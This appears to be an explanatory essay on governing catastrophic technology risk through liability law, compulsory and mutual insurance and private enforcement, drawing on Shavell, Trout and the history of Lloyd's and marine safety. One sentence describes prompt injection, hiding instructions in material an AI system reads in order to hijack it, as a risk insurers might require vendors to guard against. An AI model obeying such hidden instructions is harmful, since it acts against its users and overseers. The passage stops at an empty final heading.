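# Private governance of catastrophic technology risk through contracts, insurers and private enforcement

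## What would private governance of catastrophic risk consist of, and why consider it?

Private governance means that firms, associations or individuals, rather than a government agency, make, monitor or enforce rules. Most of it is routine, as when a card network sets security standards for shops or a fire insurer requires sprinklers. The idea becomes contentious when an activity could do more damage than its operator could pay for. Nuclear reactors and deepwater oil wells can do that much damage, and many researchers fear that advanced AI systems could too.

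Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk who writes online as So8res, starts with a smaller case in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (So8res, 2023). He imagines a neighbour who opens a factory that spreads lead dust and threatens a child's health. The dust is an externality, a cost or risk that an activity puts on people who did not agree to it and are not compensated. If the family could bill the factory for the full damage, Soares argues, the owner would have a strong reason to contain the dust or switch to another metal. He also recognises that the dispute could escalate, because a family that hires mercenaries to shut the factory may need more of them to beat the factory's own.

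Private governance offers three gentler tools. The first is insurance. If the owner is liable for the child's illness and buys insurance against that liability, the insurer could lose money because of the dust, so it has reason to measure the dust and charge more until the owner fits filters. The second is a contract backed by arbitration. The owner, the neighbours and the factory's suppliers agree in advance to be bound by the ruling of an arbitrator, a referee with no stake in the outcome, and the suppliers stop delivering to anyone who ignores a ruling. The third is private enforcement, which pays people to find and prove violations, since an owner may deny that the dust is his. The tools depend on one another, because an insurer cannot price a discharge that nobody detects and an arbitrator's award is worth little if the owner cannot pay it.

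### What an injurer owes

Insurance against harm to others is useful only where someone can make the injurer pay. Courts use two main rules. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if careless, so a driver who hits a cyclist owes damages if he was texting but not if he was driving properly. Under strict liability, an injurer pays regardless of how careful it was, so a demolition firm owes damages for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it did everything right. Negligence is the usual rule (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*), and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

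Economists compare liability rules by adding spending on care to expected harm. If *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm, society does best when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. Suppose filters for the lead factory cost $10,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of $1 million of harm from 3% to 1%. Without filters, the total is $30,000 of expected harm. With them, it is $20,000, half for the filters and half in expected harm, so the filters are worth having. A strictly liable owner bears these totals and therefore buys the filters. Negligence gives the same result if the court treats filters as due care, because an owner who fits them pays only the $10,000 for the filters, while one who doesn't faces $30,000 in expected damages.

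The rules differ in who bears the $10,000 a year of expected harm that remains after the filters are installed. Under negligence the neighbours bear it, so the owner has no reason to count it when deciding whether to open a second factory. Shavell finds that negligence leads to too much of the activity, and that the excess matters more when the harm remaining after due care is larger. This is a drawback of negligence for technologies whose worst accidents are enormous. Under strict liability a court only has to observe the harm, but under negligence it must also work out how much care would have been right, which few people outside the firm may know when the technology is new.

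Either rule deters less when injurers can escape detection. If victims can trace a polluter only one time in four, damages must be four times the harm to preserve the incentive to avoid it. This is one reason to pay people to find injurers.

Both rules also assume an injurer who can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the standard account of what happens otherwise. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. Such a person is judgment-proof, meaning that they have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause, and so they have too little reason to prevent it. Firms can be in the same position. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. It may build the plant when it should not, and then spend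 too little on running it safely. The shortfall in care is worse under strict liability, where care only lowers the odds of having to pay, than under negligence, where enough care removes the liability altogether. So although strict liability better restrains the scale of a dangerous activity, limited assets undermine it sooner.

### How insurance works, and who owns the insurer

Soares describes the basic bargain using a hundred people who each have a 1% chance of causing damage ten times what they could pay. On average, one of them will cause such damage, and if each contributes a tenth of what they could pay, the pool covers it. An insurer runs such a pool, usually as a business.

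A car policy illustrates the basic terms of insurance. The premium is the price of cover, perhaps $900 a year, and it reflects the expected loss, according to the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. The deductible is the part of a loss that the driver pays first, perhaps $500 of a repair bill. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the limit is $300,000 and the driver does $1 million of harm, the other $700,000 falls on the driver, or on the victim if the driver can't pay.

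Insurance can create moral hazard, a weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. A cyclist whose policy replaces a stolen bicycle may stop bothering with the second lock. Deductibles help a little, but in Shavell's analysis it matters more whether the insurer can see how careful the customer is. If it can, it charges *p(x)h*, so the customer again wants to minimize *x + p(x)h*, and insurance doesn't reduce care. If it cannot, people buy partial cover and take less care than they should. An insurer can check a safety valve much more easily than how well a utility trains its reactor operators, and Shavell warned that liability cover could weaken the utility's motive to train them.

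It also matters who owns the insurer and who reinsures it. Insurers buy reinsurance to pass on part of their risk. For example, a company that covers thousands of houses on one coast may pay another to cover its hurricane losses above $50 million. A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders, like a company that farmers set up to cover one another's barns. A captive is an insurer owned by a parent company or group to cover the owner's risks, as when a supermarket chain creates a subsidiary to insure its shops. A pure captive covers only its parent, so the parent still bears the loss and the inspectors answer to the people they inspect. Fortune 50 companies such as Google and Microsoft already use captives, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

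Insurance doesn't help if dangerous firms don't buy it, and the firms whose insurance would most benefit others have the least reason to buy it. A person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. In Shavell's 1986 model, an injurer who is indifferent to risk and cannot pay for the full harm buys no liability cover, and one who dislikes risk buys none if his wealth is below a certain level.

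### How much to leave to the state

Proposals for private governance differ most in the role they leave to government. At one extreme is Soares's ideal world, where government has no role and AI companies pay for the risks they impose or shut down, because nobody would trade with them otherwise. He does not expect this to happen, and in practice he advocates a state-enforced shutdown of AI development. A commenter on his post, *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, asked why whoever stops a company that refuses to pay would not in effect be a state.

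A more moderate version keeps the courts. Judges decide who owes what and officials collect it, while insurance, auditing and contracts develop in response to the threat of liability. This system uses victims' knowledge of their own injuries and costs little until something goes wrong. After that, by the estimates Shavell cites, legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. It also doesn't solve the problem of judgment-proof firms, which can't pay all the damages they owe.

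This supports combining courts with compulsory insurance, as most countries do for driving. The state sets the liability and the minimum cover, and insurers set the price and conditions. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) notes that businesses that transport hazardous waste often face similar requirements. The published version (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they cannot. It can also exclude people whose activity is worthwhile but who have few assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a mandate of this kind for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The mandate would apply only to catastrophic losses and would bar pure captives. Trout works at an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund the research but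 would presumably benefit from the mandate.

The last group of proposals gives the state the largest role. Government sets the safety outcome and licenses private bodies to write the detailed rules and check compliance. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a market of such regulators for AI in 2023, and Dean Ball proposed a related scheme in 2025. Trout prefers insurance because the industry already exists and governments already know how to supervise it. Another difference is that an insurer loses its own money when it misjudges a risk, whereas a licensed regulator does so only if its licence is designed that way.

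### Why not simply regulate?

The case against relying on government rests on several weaknesses. Agencies write rules slowly and technologies change quickly. The people who best understand a new machine work for the company that makes it. An agency can fall under the influence of the industry it oversees, which political scientists call capture. Politicians face voters every few years, so they gain little by preventing an accident that might happen once in a century. And an agency's authority stops at the border. Insurance can reach further: CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how tankers carrying Iranian oil could not unload once they lost access to the liability cover that nearly all major oil terminals demand. (Even there, insurers had that power only because the terminals insisted on cover.)

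Governments are also poor at charging for the risk they carry. They cannot credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or a vital industry, so they act as insurer of last resort whether or not anyone has paid. Trout points to the US terrorism insurance programme, which charges essentially flat rates and does so only after an attack. Trout also cites evidence that the programme has made insurers less careful.

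The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows several of these faults at once. On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 men on the rig and spreading oil across the Gulf. The responsible agency, the Minerals Management Service, also collected the government's revenue from drilling. The national commission that investigated the spill concluded that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). The agency's funding stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater wells, according to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. Its rules also did not require a negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside a cemented well to see whether anything leaks in. The crew ran one anyway but misread it, and the commission called that misreading a major contributor to the blowout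 (in text reposted as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure*, 2011). The case is good evidence of slow rules, limited expertise and a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence about electoral horizons, where the argument rests on incentives alone.

But the same disaster is at least as damaging to the case for private governance. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, concluded that the offshore industry will not adequately reduce its risks without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone is not enough. The industry's superior knowledge did not prevent the disaster. Halliburton, the contractor, supplied cement of a kind that had repeatedly failed its own laboratory tests. Companies can also be short-sighted. In 2003, corroded pipes let a gas line rupture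 on a North Sea platform, where a BP engineer told the commission the company was running a depleted field at minimum cost because it was about to sell. Private standard-setters can be captured too. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reported the commission's finding that the American Petroleum Institute could not set standards reliably while it was also the industry's chief lobbyist. Trout's list of insurers' failures includes underpricing risk to win market share and helping clients hide information.

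Neither liability nor regulation is better in general, so the choice depends on the particular risk. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* compares them on four factors: who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. With catastrophic technology, the firm's greater knowledge favours liability, but its inability to pay favours regulation. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) showed that using both is generally better than using either alone. An insurer is attractive because it might supply some of what each lacks, with inspectors who can learn the technology and capital that a court can reach.

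### What counts as catastrophic

Trout sets the threshold at accidents that cost more than $100 million, happen rarely and strike suddenly, such as a reactor meltdown or a major oil spill. Losses above that threshold range up to human extinction. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost tens of billions, and Covid-19 cost the United States alone an estimated $16 trillion.

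Private arrangements may work at one point on this range and fail at another. A large company can pay a $100 million judgment from its own funds, so ordinary liability gives it a reason to be careful. Covering losses in the tens of billions takes many insurers and reinsurers, and they may withdraw. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, insurers restricted terrorism cover or left the market, and the US government had to step in. No private pool could cover losses in the trillions. An insurer whose policy is capped at $1 billion would lose the same amount in a $10 billion accident as in a $10 trillion one, so it has reason to prevent both but no reason to work harder on the worse one. This is the judgment-proof problem again, with the insurer in the developer's position. With extinction, even that incentive disappears, because nobody would be left to make a claim.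 An insurer could sell extinction cover cheaply and never pay out, so anyone who wants the price to restrain the developer has to collect the money beforehand.

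## How can an insurer make the firms it covers safer?

An insurer collects its premium before any accident happens, so it can charge for harm that a firm could never pay for afterwards. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets could cause $20 billion of harm. The chance of an accident is 1% a year, and a precaution costing $30 million a year would cut it to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce expected harm from $200 million a year to $100 million, which is well worth its cost to society. But the firm can't lose more than its $1 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $10 million a year to $5 million, and it declines the precaution.

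Suppose the law requires the firm to buy cover for the full $20 billion, and the insurer can see whether the precaution is in place. The fair premium, which equals the expected payout, is $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. The firm saves $100 million by spending $30 million, so it takes the precaution. If the insurer cannot see the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way. The firm would then get nothing back for its $30 million, because the insurer bears the whole loss. Without insurance it would at least get back the $5 million, so being insured gives it less reason to be careful.

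Even a premium that ignores care has some effect, because a firm that earns less than $200 million a year from the activity will give it up rather than pay that much to insure it. Trout argues that an insurer that can't judge an AI developer's safety practices can still charge according to the scale of the developer's operations, which discourages excessive activity even if it does little to make the developer more careful.

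The amount of cover also matters. With a $2 billion policy, the precaution would lower the fair premium by only $10 million. The firm would also gain the original $5 million, because an accident this large would still wipe out its own assets, but the total of $15 million is less than the $30 million the precaution costs. The firm would choose the precaution only if the policy exceeded $5 billion. Full cover may be hard to find, since Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion.

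The example leaves out the firm's future profits, which its owners would also lose if an accident bankrupted it. If those profits were worth more than $5 billion, the firm would take the precaution without insurance. But Trout also describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the desire to protect future profits can make a firm less careful. A firm that is more likely to fail from poor sales than from an accident may cut safety spending to stay in business, and so take even less care than its limited assets would suggest.

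### The insurer's tools

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue catalogued the methods insurers use to make firms safer in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, sort much the same activities into seven categories, from pricing to dealings with public regulators. The methods differ in how much the insurer has to observe, and some are less effective when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes.

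**Risk-based premiums** require the insurer to estimate how likely each firm is to cause a loss. It can use application forms, site surveys and past claims. Past claims may be enough for common accidents, so a delivery company whose vans often crash pays more the next year. But past claims are little help with catastrophes. The firm in the example has a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident if it skips the precaution and a 95% chance if it takes it, so ten years without an accident is weak evidence that it took the precaution. The insurer has to examine the precaution itself and estimate how much it reduces the risk. If it can do that, it can offer a matching discount and let the firm decide whether the discount is worth the cost of the precaution. Ben-Shahar and Logue see this as an advantage over uniform rules, which make every firm adopt a measure even where it costs more than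 it saves.

**Deductibles** need much less information, because the insurer only has to observe the loss. But a firm can't pay a deductible larger than its assets. Even with a $1 billion deductible, the firm in the example would again gain only $5 million from a $30 million precaution. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who criticise the idea that insurers act as regulators, argue that a deductible is just the part of the risk that nobody has insured. Trout, who reports their argument, replies that small deductibles can change behaviour more than their size suggests. That may be true of a driver with a $500 deductible, but it helps little when an accident could cause $20 billion in losses.

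**Inspection** gives the insurer the information it needs to set prices. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste, and some car insurers use devices that record how customers drive. To inspect a site, the insurer needs access to it and staff who understand what they find there. Inspectors often give advice too, since a firm may know which precautions it has taken but not how much each one reduces the risk. But an American insurer that takes over enough of a customer's safety work can itself become liable for an accident. Avraham and Porat's *The Dark Side of Insurance* gives this as one reason insurers hold back.

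**Conditions of cover** require a firm to meet a yes-or-no safety test, such as having working sprinklers in its warehouse. The insurer has to know that the measure is worthwhile and check that it stays in place, but it needn't calculate a separate discount for each customer. Conditions are therefore useful when a technology is too new for insurers to price its risks precisely. Trout suggests that insurers could require AI vendors to guard against prompt injection, in which someone tries to hijack an AI system by hiding instructions in material it reads.

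An insurer can **refuse** to cover a firm, but it must first recognise that it doesn't want that customer at any reasonable price. The effect of refusal depends on whether the firm can operate without insurance. When terrorism insurance became scarce after the 2001 attacks, major construction projects stopped because bank loans often required it, according to Trout. A dangerous firm can carry on uninsured if neither the law nor a lender requires insurance.

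**Safety codes** depend on patterns visible only across many customers, so insurers pool their claims data. The resulting rules are specific, whereas negligence law often leaves firms unsure what "due care" means until a court decides. In an early example from *Innovating Liability* (Lior, 2023), British fire insurers lost money on the first textile factories because they had based their premiums on domestic workshops. As they learned more about the new buildings, they began to influence the materials and design of mills and warehouses.

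**Safety research** requires insurers to study the causes of accidents as well as their frequency. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models and publishes ratings, and home insurers have funded a laboratory that tests buildings in artificial hurricanes. Such research may be worthwhile for an insurer even when it isn't for any single customer. Trout's example is a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner has no financial reason to consider the benefit to the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does.

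**Lobbying for stricter law** requires evidence that a rule would reduce claims, but the state enforces the rule, so the insurer doesn't have to monitor each customer. American car insurers, for instance, lobbied for compulsory airbags. A law also binds the customers of rival insurers, so nobody can escape it by switching insurers.

**Contesting claims** moves the investigation to after the accident. The insurer checks what the firm did and what it wrote on its application, and may refuse to pay if it finds a serious falsehood. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that this costs less than checking every application, because few customers make a large claim. But the threat of refusing to pay is weak in a catastrophe, for the same reason a deductible is. If the insurer refused to pay after the $20 billion accident, the firm would lose its $1 billion and the victims would go without the other $19 billion.

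For catastrophic risks, an insurer's most useful tools affect the firm before an accident. Most require the insurer to understand the firm's operations, which is hardest when the technology is new.

### When does insurance reduce harm overall?

Insurance encourages firms to be careless, and an insurer's inspections may do no more than offset this. In December 2025, Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposed a model of when insurers make firms safer than they would be without insurance.

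The model begins with an ideal world where firms are rational, well informed and able to pay, and where courts apply the law correctly. In that world, liability alone leads firms to take the right amount of care, so insurance can't improve on it. In reality, firms have reasons to take too little care, which Trout calls distortions. Insurance reduces care further through moral hazard, but the insurer's safety efforts increase it. If those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, the firm causes less harm than it would without insurance. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect. Larger initial distortions leave more room for this effect.

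In the example of the $20 billion accident, limited assets distort the company's incentives, but Trout lists several other distortions. A company may neglect safety research because its competitors could use the results for free. It may expect a government bailout. Its managers may hold their posts for only a few years, and people often treat very small probabilities as if they were zero. Insurers are better placed to take rare disasters seriously, partly because regulators make them. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year of foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence.

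Trout expects insurers to make less difference when the likely victims are the firm's customers. People may stop buying a power tool that injures its users, which gives the manufacturer a reason to improve it even without liability. People who live near a chemical plant have no such influence, because they are not its customers. Insurers therefore have the most potential to make firms safer on net when the risk is a rare disaster that would harm outsiders.

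If competition makes being first to market worth more to a company than the damages it expects to pay, a premium equal to those damages won't change its decision. In that case, Trout argues, the insurer has to set a minimum standard or itself invest in safety.

How much of the potential insurers realise depends on four things:

- **The policyholder.** A few large firms repay close attention better than thousands of small shops. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of it.
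- **The risk.** Insurers struggle when harm takes decades to appear. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the costliest lawsuits came much later, too late for higher premiums to change how their employers had behaved.
- **The insurer.** Specialists and mutuals tend to do more to prevent losses than general insurers owned by investors.
- **The insurance market.** Insurers competing for customers may charge too little, or spend too little on research that helps their rivals.

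Insurers usually start covering a new type of risk by selling small policies and waiting to see what claims arrive. They can't do this when the first claim might ruin them, so they tend not to offer cover. Trout finds that when governments have pushed insurers to cover such risks, the insurers have tried to model them in advance.

The model is a good guide to where insurance might help, but Trout draws mostly on theory and does not try to measure the opposing forces. The model therefore can't show whether an insurer's efforts would outweigh moral hazard in a particular industry.

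### Are insurers really regulators?

Ben-Shahar and Logue are optimistic because they think an insurer can profit by making the firms it covers safer. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and win customers from its competitors. Once it has sold a policy, it also keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss it helps to prevent.

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that the law can assign a risk to the insurer best able to observe it. When a defective saw injures someone, the cost may fall on the victim's health insurer or the manufacturer's liability insurer. Health insurers rarely know which saws their customers own, but a manufacturer's insurer can ask how the company designs and tests its products. They count this as an argument for making manufacturers strictly liable.

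Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) doubt that insurers often make the firms they cover safer. As Avraham and Porat summarise their argument, the evidence suggests that insurance tends to make loss prevention worse overall, and much of what looks like regulation by insurers may only offset this effect. For example, if a homeowner would have bought a smoke alarm had she been uninsured, an insurer that persuades her to buy one has only restored the care that its policy removed. Trout accepts that moral hazard is a danger, but answers that uninsured firms often take too little care, so insurers can sometimes make firms more careful than they would be without insurance.

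#### Competitors can copy safety improvements

Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that an insurer may not keep the benefit of its own research. Suppose it spends $5 million finding a safer way for chemical plants to store a solvent. Once its customers have adopted the method, a rival that spent nothing can offer them cheaper cover. Some customers may decide they are now safe enough to go without insurance. Either possibility gives the insurer less reason to do the research.

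Trout replies that compulsory insurance would stop customers from leaving the market, and that an insurer with few or no competitors would keep more of the gains. Trout cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in prevention.

But a monopoly creates a different problem under negligence, because courts often judge whether a firm was careful by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore limit its payouts by discouraging any firm from raising the standard. Trout sees this as a reason to prefer strict liability, under which the insurer pays for the harm whatever the usual practice is.

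#### Reducing liability is not the same as reducing harm

A liability insurer loses money when its customer has to pay damages, not whenever its customer causes harm, so its losses can fall without the customer becoming any safer. For example, if a firm shreds a report about a faulty valve, victims may find it harder to prove negligence, but the valve is still faulty. The insurer may also prefer to pay for lawyers rather than repairs if the lawyers cost less.

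Avraham and Porat report that after the US Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "supervisor" in workplace harassment cases, employment insurers generally advised employers on how to avoid or defend claims, not on how to prevent harassment. Insurers of company directors may avoid giving safety advice because a director who knows about a risk is easier to sue. In computer security, according to Trout, insurers' lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the firm that was attacked.

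Trout proposes strict liability and disclosure rules. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, so a firm gains less by hiding evidence of it, and disclosure rules make that evidence harder to hide. These measures would reduce the problem considerably, but probably not eliminate it. A firm could still deny that it caused the harm, and destroying records might help it do so. That could be a serious problem with a new technology whose failures few outsiders understand.

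Insurers could also lobby to weaken liability law. Trout considers this less of a threat, because lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and one study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found that insurers had surprisingly little influence.

#### Insurers need some risk to stay in business

Avraham and Porat argue that each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer accidents, but that insurers as a group benefit if society remains somewhat riskier than it should be. Without fires, for example, nobody would buy fire insurance. But insurers don't want unlimited risk, because customers would then give up the activity or find insurance too expensive.

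Avraham and Porat's examples include self-driving cars, which they expect to prevent about 90% of fatal traffic accidents. They also expect the cars to shrink the insurance industry's largest line of business by an estimated 60% by 2050. Commentators have accused insurers of trying to slow the technology down, but Avraham and Porat do not claim to know whether insurers deliberately keep risks high. Car insurers sometimes support measures that reduce risks, as they did in the campaign for airbags.

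Trout argues that insurers would have less to fear from falling risk if the law required customers to keep buying cover. This answers only part of the objection, because premiums could still shrink even if customers had to keep buying.

Avraham and Porat do accept that insurers try to prevent extreme losses that strike many policyholders at once, since such losses could bankrupt an insurer. This exception is important because it covers many of the disasters for which private governance might be most valuable. But it applies only to insurers that have agreed to bear the risk, and many exclude catastrophes from their policies instead.

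### Why mutuals and specialists do better

A mutual avoids some of these conflicts because its policyholders own it. If its research reduces accidents, the members benefit through lower premiums or a share of the surplus, and no outside shareholders profit from charging them more. The members also understand one another's technology and have to help pay for one another's accidents, so they have the knowledge and the motive to put pressure on a careless member. According to Trout, nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting successfully as regulators involve mutuals, including the one that American nuclear operators own.

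An investor-owned insurer can gain some of the same expertise by specialising. If it covers only one industry, it can afford to employ engineers from that industry and inspect sites regularly. Trout says that even sceptics of regulation by insurance accept that specialist insurers can be effective.

A mutual is also more independent than a pure captive, because no single firm controls its board. But a mutual of five firms like the one in the example would have only $5 billion in member assets behind it, far less than the $20 billion that one accident could cost. The firms would still need reinsurance or another source of funds.

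Common ownership of a mutual insurer also does not align its members' interests with those of victims. Every member might benefit from a lower legal standard of care, or from keeping an embarrassing report out of court. A mutual is likely to be better than an ordinary insurer at spotting a dangerous practice, but it still needs outside pressure to make that practice public.

### Why insurance does not cover intended harm

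Insurers can pool losses only if customers don't choose when to cause them. Someone who planned to poison a reservoir could buy a policy the day before, and the insurer would have to charge as much as it expected to pay out. The policy would also remove the financial penalty for the crime. Regulation by insurance therefore applies to accidents rather than deliberate harm, and Trout concludes that insurers "will never replace the police."

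Insurance can cover deliberate harm if the policyholder didn't intend it. A factory owner can insure against arson by a stranger, and an AI developer might likewise insure against its liability for a crime that someone else committed with its system. Such risks are harder for insurers to manage, because criminals change their methods and may target people who have insurance. Kidnappers, for example, may demand a larger ransom if they expect an insurer to pay it.

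Recklessness falls between accident and intention. Insurers may refuse a claim if the policyholder was grossly negligent, and many American states forbid them to cover punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to deter misconduct. Avraham and Porat report that insurers often avoid this ban by writing policies under the law of a place that allows such cover. Excluding reckless conduct preserves some deterrence, but it can leave victims with only the firm's own assets to claim against. A compulsory scheme could instead require the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover what it can from the firm.

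## What did Lloyd's of London and marine insurance do for safety?

For more than three centuries, marine insurers have covered ships they rarely see. Much of the business grew up around Lloyd's of London, which began in the 1680s as Edward Lloyd's coffee house, where merchants met people willing to insure their voyages. Lloyd's is still a marketplace, not an insurance company. Its members put up capital through dozens of syndicates, whose underwriters decide which risks to accept. A broker with a ship to insure goes first to an underwriter who knows that kind of ship. This lead underwriter sets the price and terms and takes perhaps 10% of the risk. The broker then goes to other underwriters until they have taken the rest.

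Splitting a ship's risk among underwriters keeps one wreck from ruining any of them, but it weakens each underwriter's reason to investigate. Someone who stands to lose £100 on a ship won't pay £50 to have it inspected. To get around this, underwriters shared information as well as risk. *Lloyd's List* printed news of ships from 1734, and agents in foreign ports later sent in reports of wrecks. In 1760 customers of Lloyd's coffee house founded what became Lloyd's Register, which sent surveyors to examine ships and gave subscribers a book of the ships' grades. "A1" came to mean a sound hull with good equipment.

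The grades let an underwriter in London price a ship he had never seen. Suppose half of all ships have a 2% chance of sinking on a voyage and the other half a 6% chance. An underwriter who can't tell them apart must charge about 4%, or £400 for a £10,000 ship. With the grades, he will charge £200 for the sound ship and £600 for the bad one, so the owner of the bad ship can save £400 a voyage in premiums by repairing it.

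The early grades were based largely on a ship's age and where it was built, which were less useful to underwriters than its condition. Shipowners resented this and published a rival register in 1799. The two registers merged in 1834 under a committee that included shipowners, and the Register has been separate from the Lloyd's market ever since. Owners pay for the surveys and can switch to a competing society, which gives surveyors some reason to be lenient. In the early years, the state did little beyond providing courts to enforce the policies. Sailors, who could drown if a surveyor made a mistake, were not parties to the insurance.

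### Coffin ships and the load line

In the nineteenth century, critics accused some shipowners of profiting from wrecks. Under a common type of marine policy, the owner and underwriter agreed in advance on the ship's value, and the underwriter paid that amount if it sank. An owner who insured a £6,000 ship for £8,000 would gain £2,000 by losing it. This incentive is stronger than ordinary moral hazard, in which the owner only cares less about a loss. An underwriter who had insured £100 of that amount had little to gain from hiring lawyers to contest the claim.

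In 1836 a House of Commons committee listed excessive insurance among the causes of losses at sea, but Parliament did not legislate on it until 1906, according to William Glover's *Samuel Plimsoll and the 1880 Carriage of Grain Legislation* (2020). The best-known campaigner was Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and Liberal MP. In 1870 he proposed inspecting all vessels, limiting how much of a ship's value its owner could insure, and adopting a maximum load line, a mark on the hull showing how deep a loaded ship may safely sit (King, *Saving Seamen's Lives (part 2)*). In *Our Seamen* (1873), he reported that nearly 1,000 sailors a year were drowning around British shores, according to Spartacus Educational's *Merchant Shipping Act*.

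Once sailors had signed on to one of these "coffin ships", the law could imprison them for refusing to board. The Camden New Journal reports that courts jailed 1,628 men between 1870 and 1872 for refusing ships they thought unseaworthy. The sailors' contract was with the owner, and the state used it to keep them aboard.

Writers still disagree about how far insurance was to blame for shipwrecks. Nautilus Federation's *Plimsoll draws the line*, written for an alliance of seafarers' unions, describes "murderous insurance scams" in which owners knowingly sent out ships likely to founder. The historian William Glover is much more sceptical of Plimsoll. He relies partly on a rebuttal published in 1873 by his ancestor's brother, the shipowner John Glover, who sat on the committee of Lloyd's Register and became a Lloyd's underwriter in 1874. But the rebuttal used Plimsoll's own figures. Those figures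 showed that bad weather caused the largest share of wrecks. Careless crews caused about a third as many as weather did, and defects in the ship or its equipment caused a little over half as many as careless crews. Newer ships were lost in greater proportion than old ones. The Irish Sea had the most deaths but only 7% of the wrecks, while 56% of wrecks happened on the east coast, where rotten old coal ships were most common. There were 200 fewer deaths in 1871 than in 1861, although shipping had grown.

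These figures are good evidence that rotten hulls were not the main cause of losses. They are weaker evidence about overloading, because an overloaded ship usually sinks in a storm and so may be counted as a loss to weather. An owner could also overload and over-insure a new ship as easily as an old one. The figures don't show how many owners wanted their ships to sink. The record does support the claim that over-insurance gave some owners a reason not to care whether their ships sank, and that underwriters had not stopped it decades after Parliament heard about it.

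The state's first remedies were weak. A Royal Commission found several errors in Plimsoll's claims and did not recommend a load line. A temporary Act in 1875 let the Board of Trade detain ships it thought unseaworthy, and the Merchant Shipping Act of 1876 made this power permanent. The 1876 Act also required owners to mark a load line but let them choose where, and some painted it on the funnel, according to the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Samuel Plimsoll*. In 1885 an expert committee produced tables for placing the line, and Parliament made them binding in 1890. The committee drew on earlier tables by the chief surveyor of Lloyd's Register, so a private body supplied much of the knowledge behind the legal requirement.

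Insurers did better with grain, which can shift in the hold and capsize a ship. From 1860, underwriters in New York refused to insure a grain cargo unless the crew stowed it according to their rules. In Britain the Royal Commission left such precautions to owners and captains. Parliament passed a law in 1880, after a committee recommended making compulsory the precautions that most shipowners already took voluntarily.

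Plimsoll also wanted every ship to carry a certificate of seaworthiness from the government or Lloyd's Register. His opponents pointed out that the certificate would protect the owner from legal action if the ship sank anyway.

### The shipowners' mutual clubs

Ordinary hull policies left owners exposed to claims by other people. They typically paid only three-quarters of the damage that a ship did to another in a collision, and from 1846 British law let the families of people killed by negligence sue for compensation. Shipowners responded by forming mutuals, the first of them in 1855, to cover what the underwriters would not. These are the protection and indemnity clubs, or P&I clubs, which now insure liabilities to third parties for about 90% of the world's merchant fleet, according to Windward's *What Role Did Marine Insurers Play in Halting Hormuz Traffic?*

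The clubs that provide shipowners' liability cover compete for members but share their largest claims and buy reinsurance together, so each has a reason to care about the ships that the others insure. They generally require a ship to keep its grade with an approved surveying society. If a ship fails a survey, its owner may lose the grade and the liability cover, and losing the cover means losing access to most major oil terminals.

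Dockworkers, passengers and coastal towns are not members of the club that insures the ship. Club rules traditionally required a shipowner to pay the victim first and then claim the money back. In 1990 Britain's highest court held that clubs could rely on this rule even when the owner was insolvent, so a victim could win in court and still get nothing from a well-funded insurer. Governments fixed this for oil spills by requiring tankers to carry insurance and letting victims sue the insurer directly. Governments also cap what a shipowner owes, usually according to the size of the ship, which makes the risk easier to insure but leaves victims to bear the rest of a very large loss.

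### Salvage and oil spills

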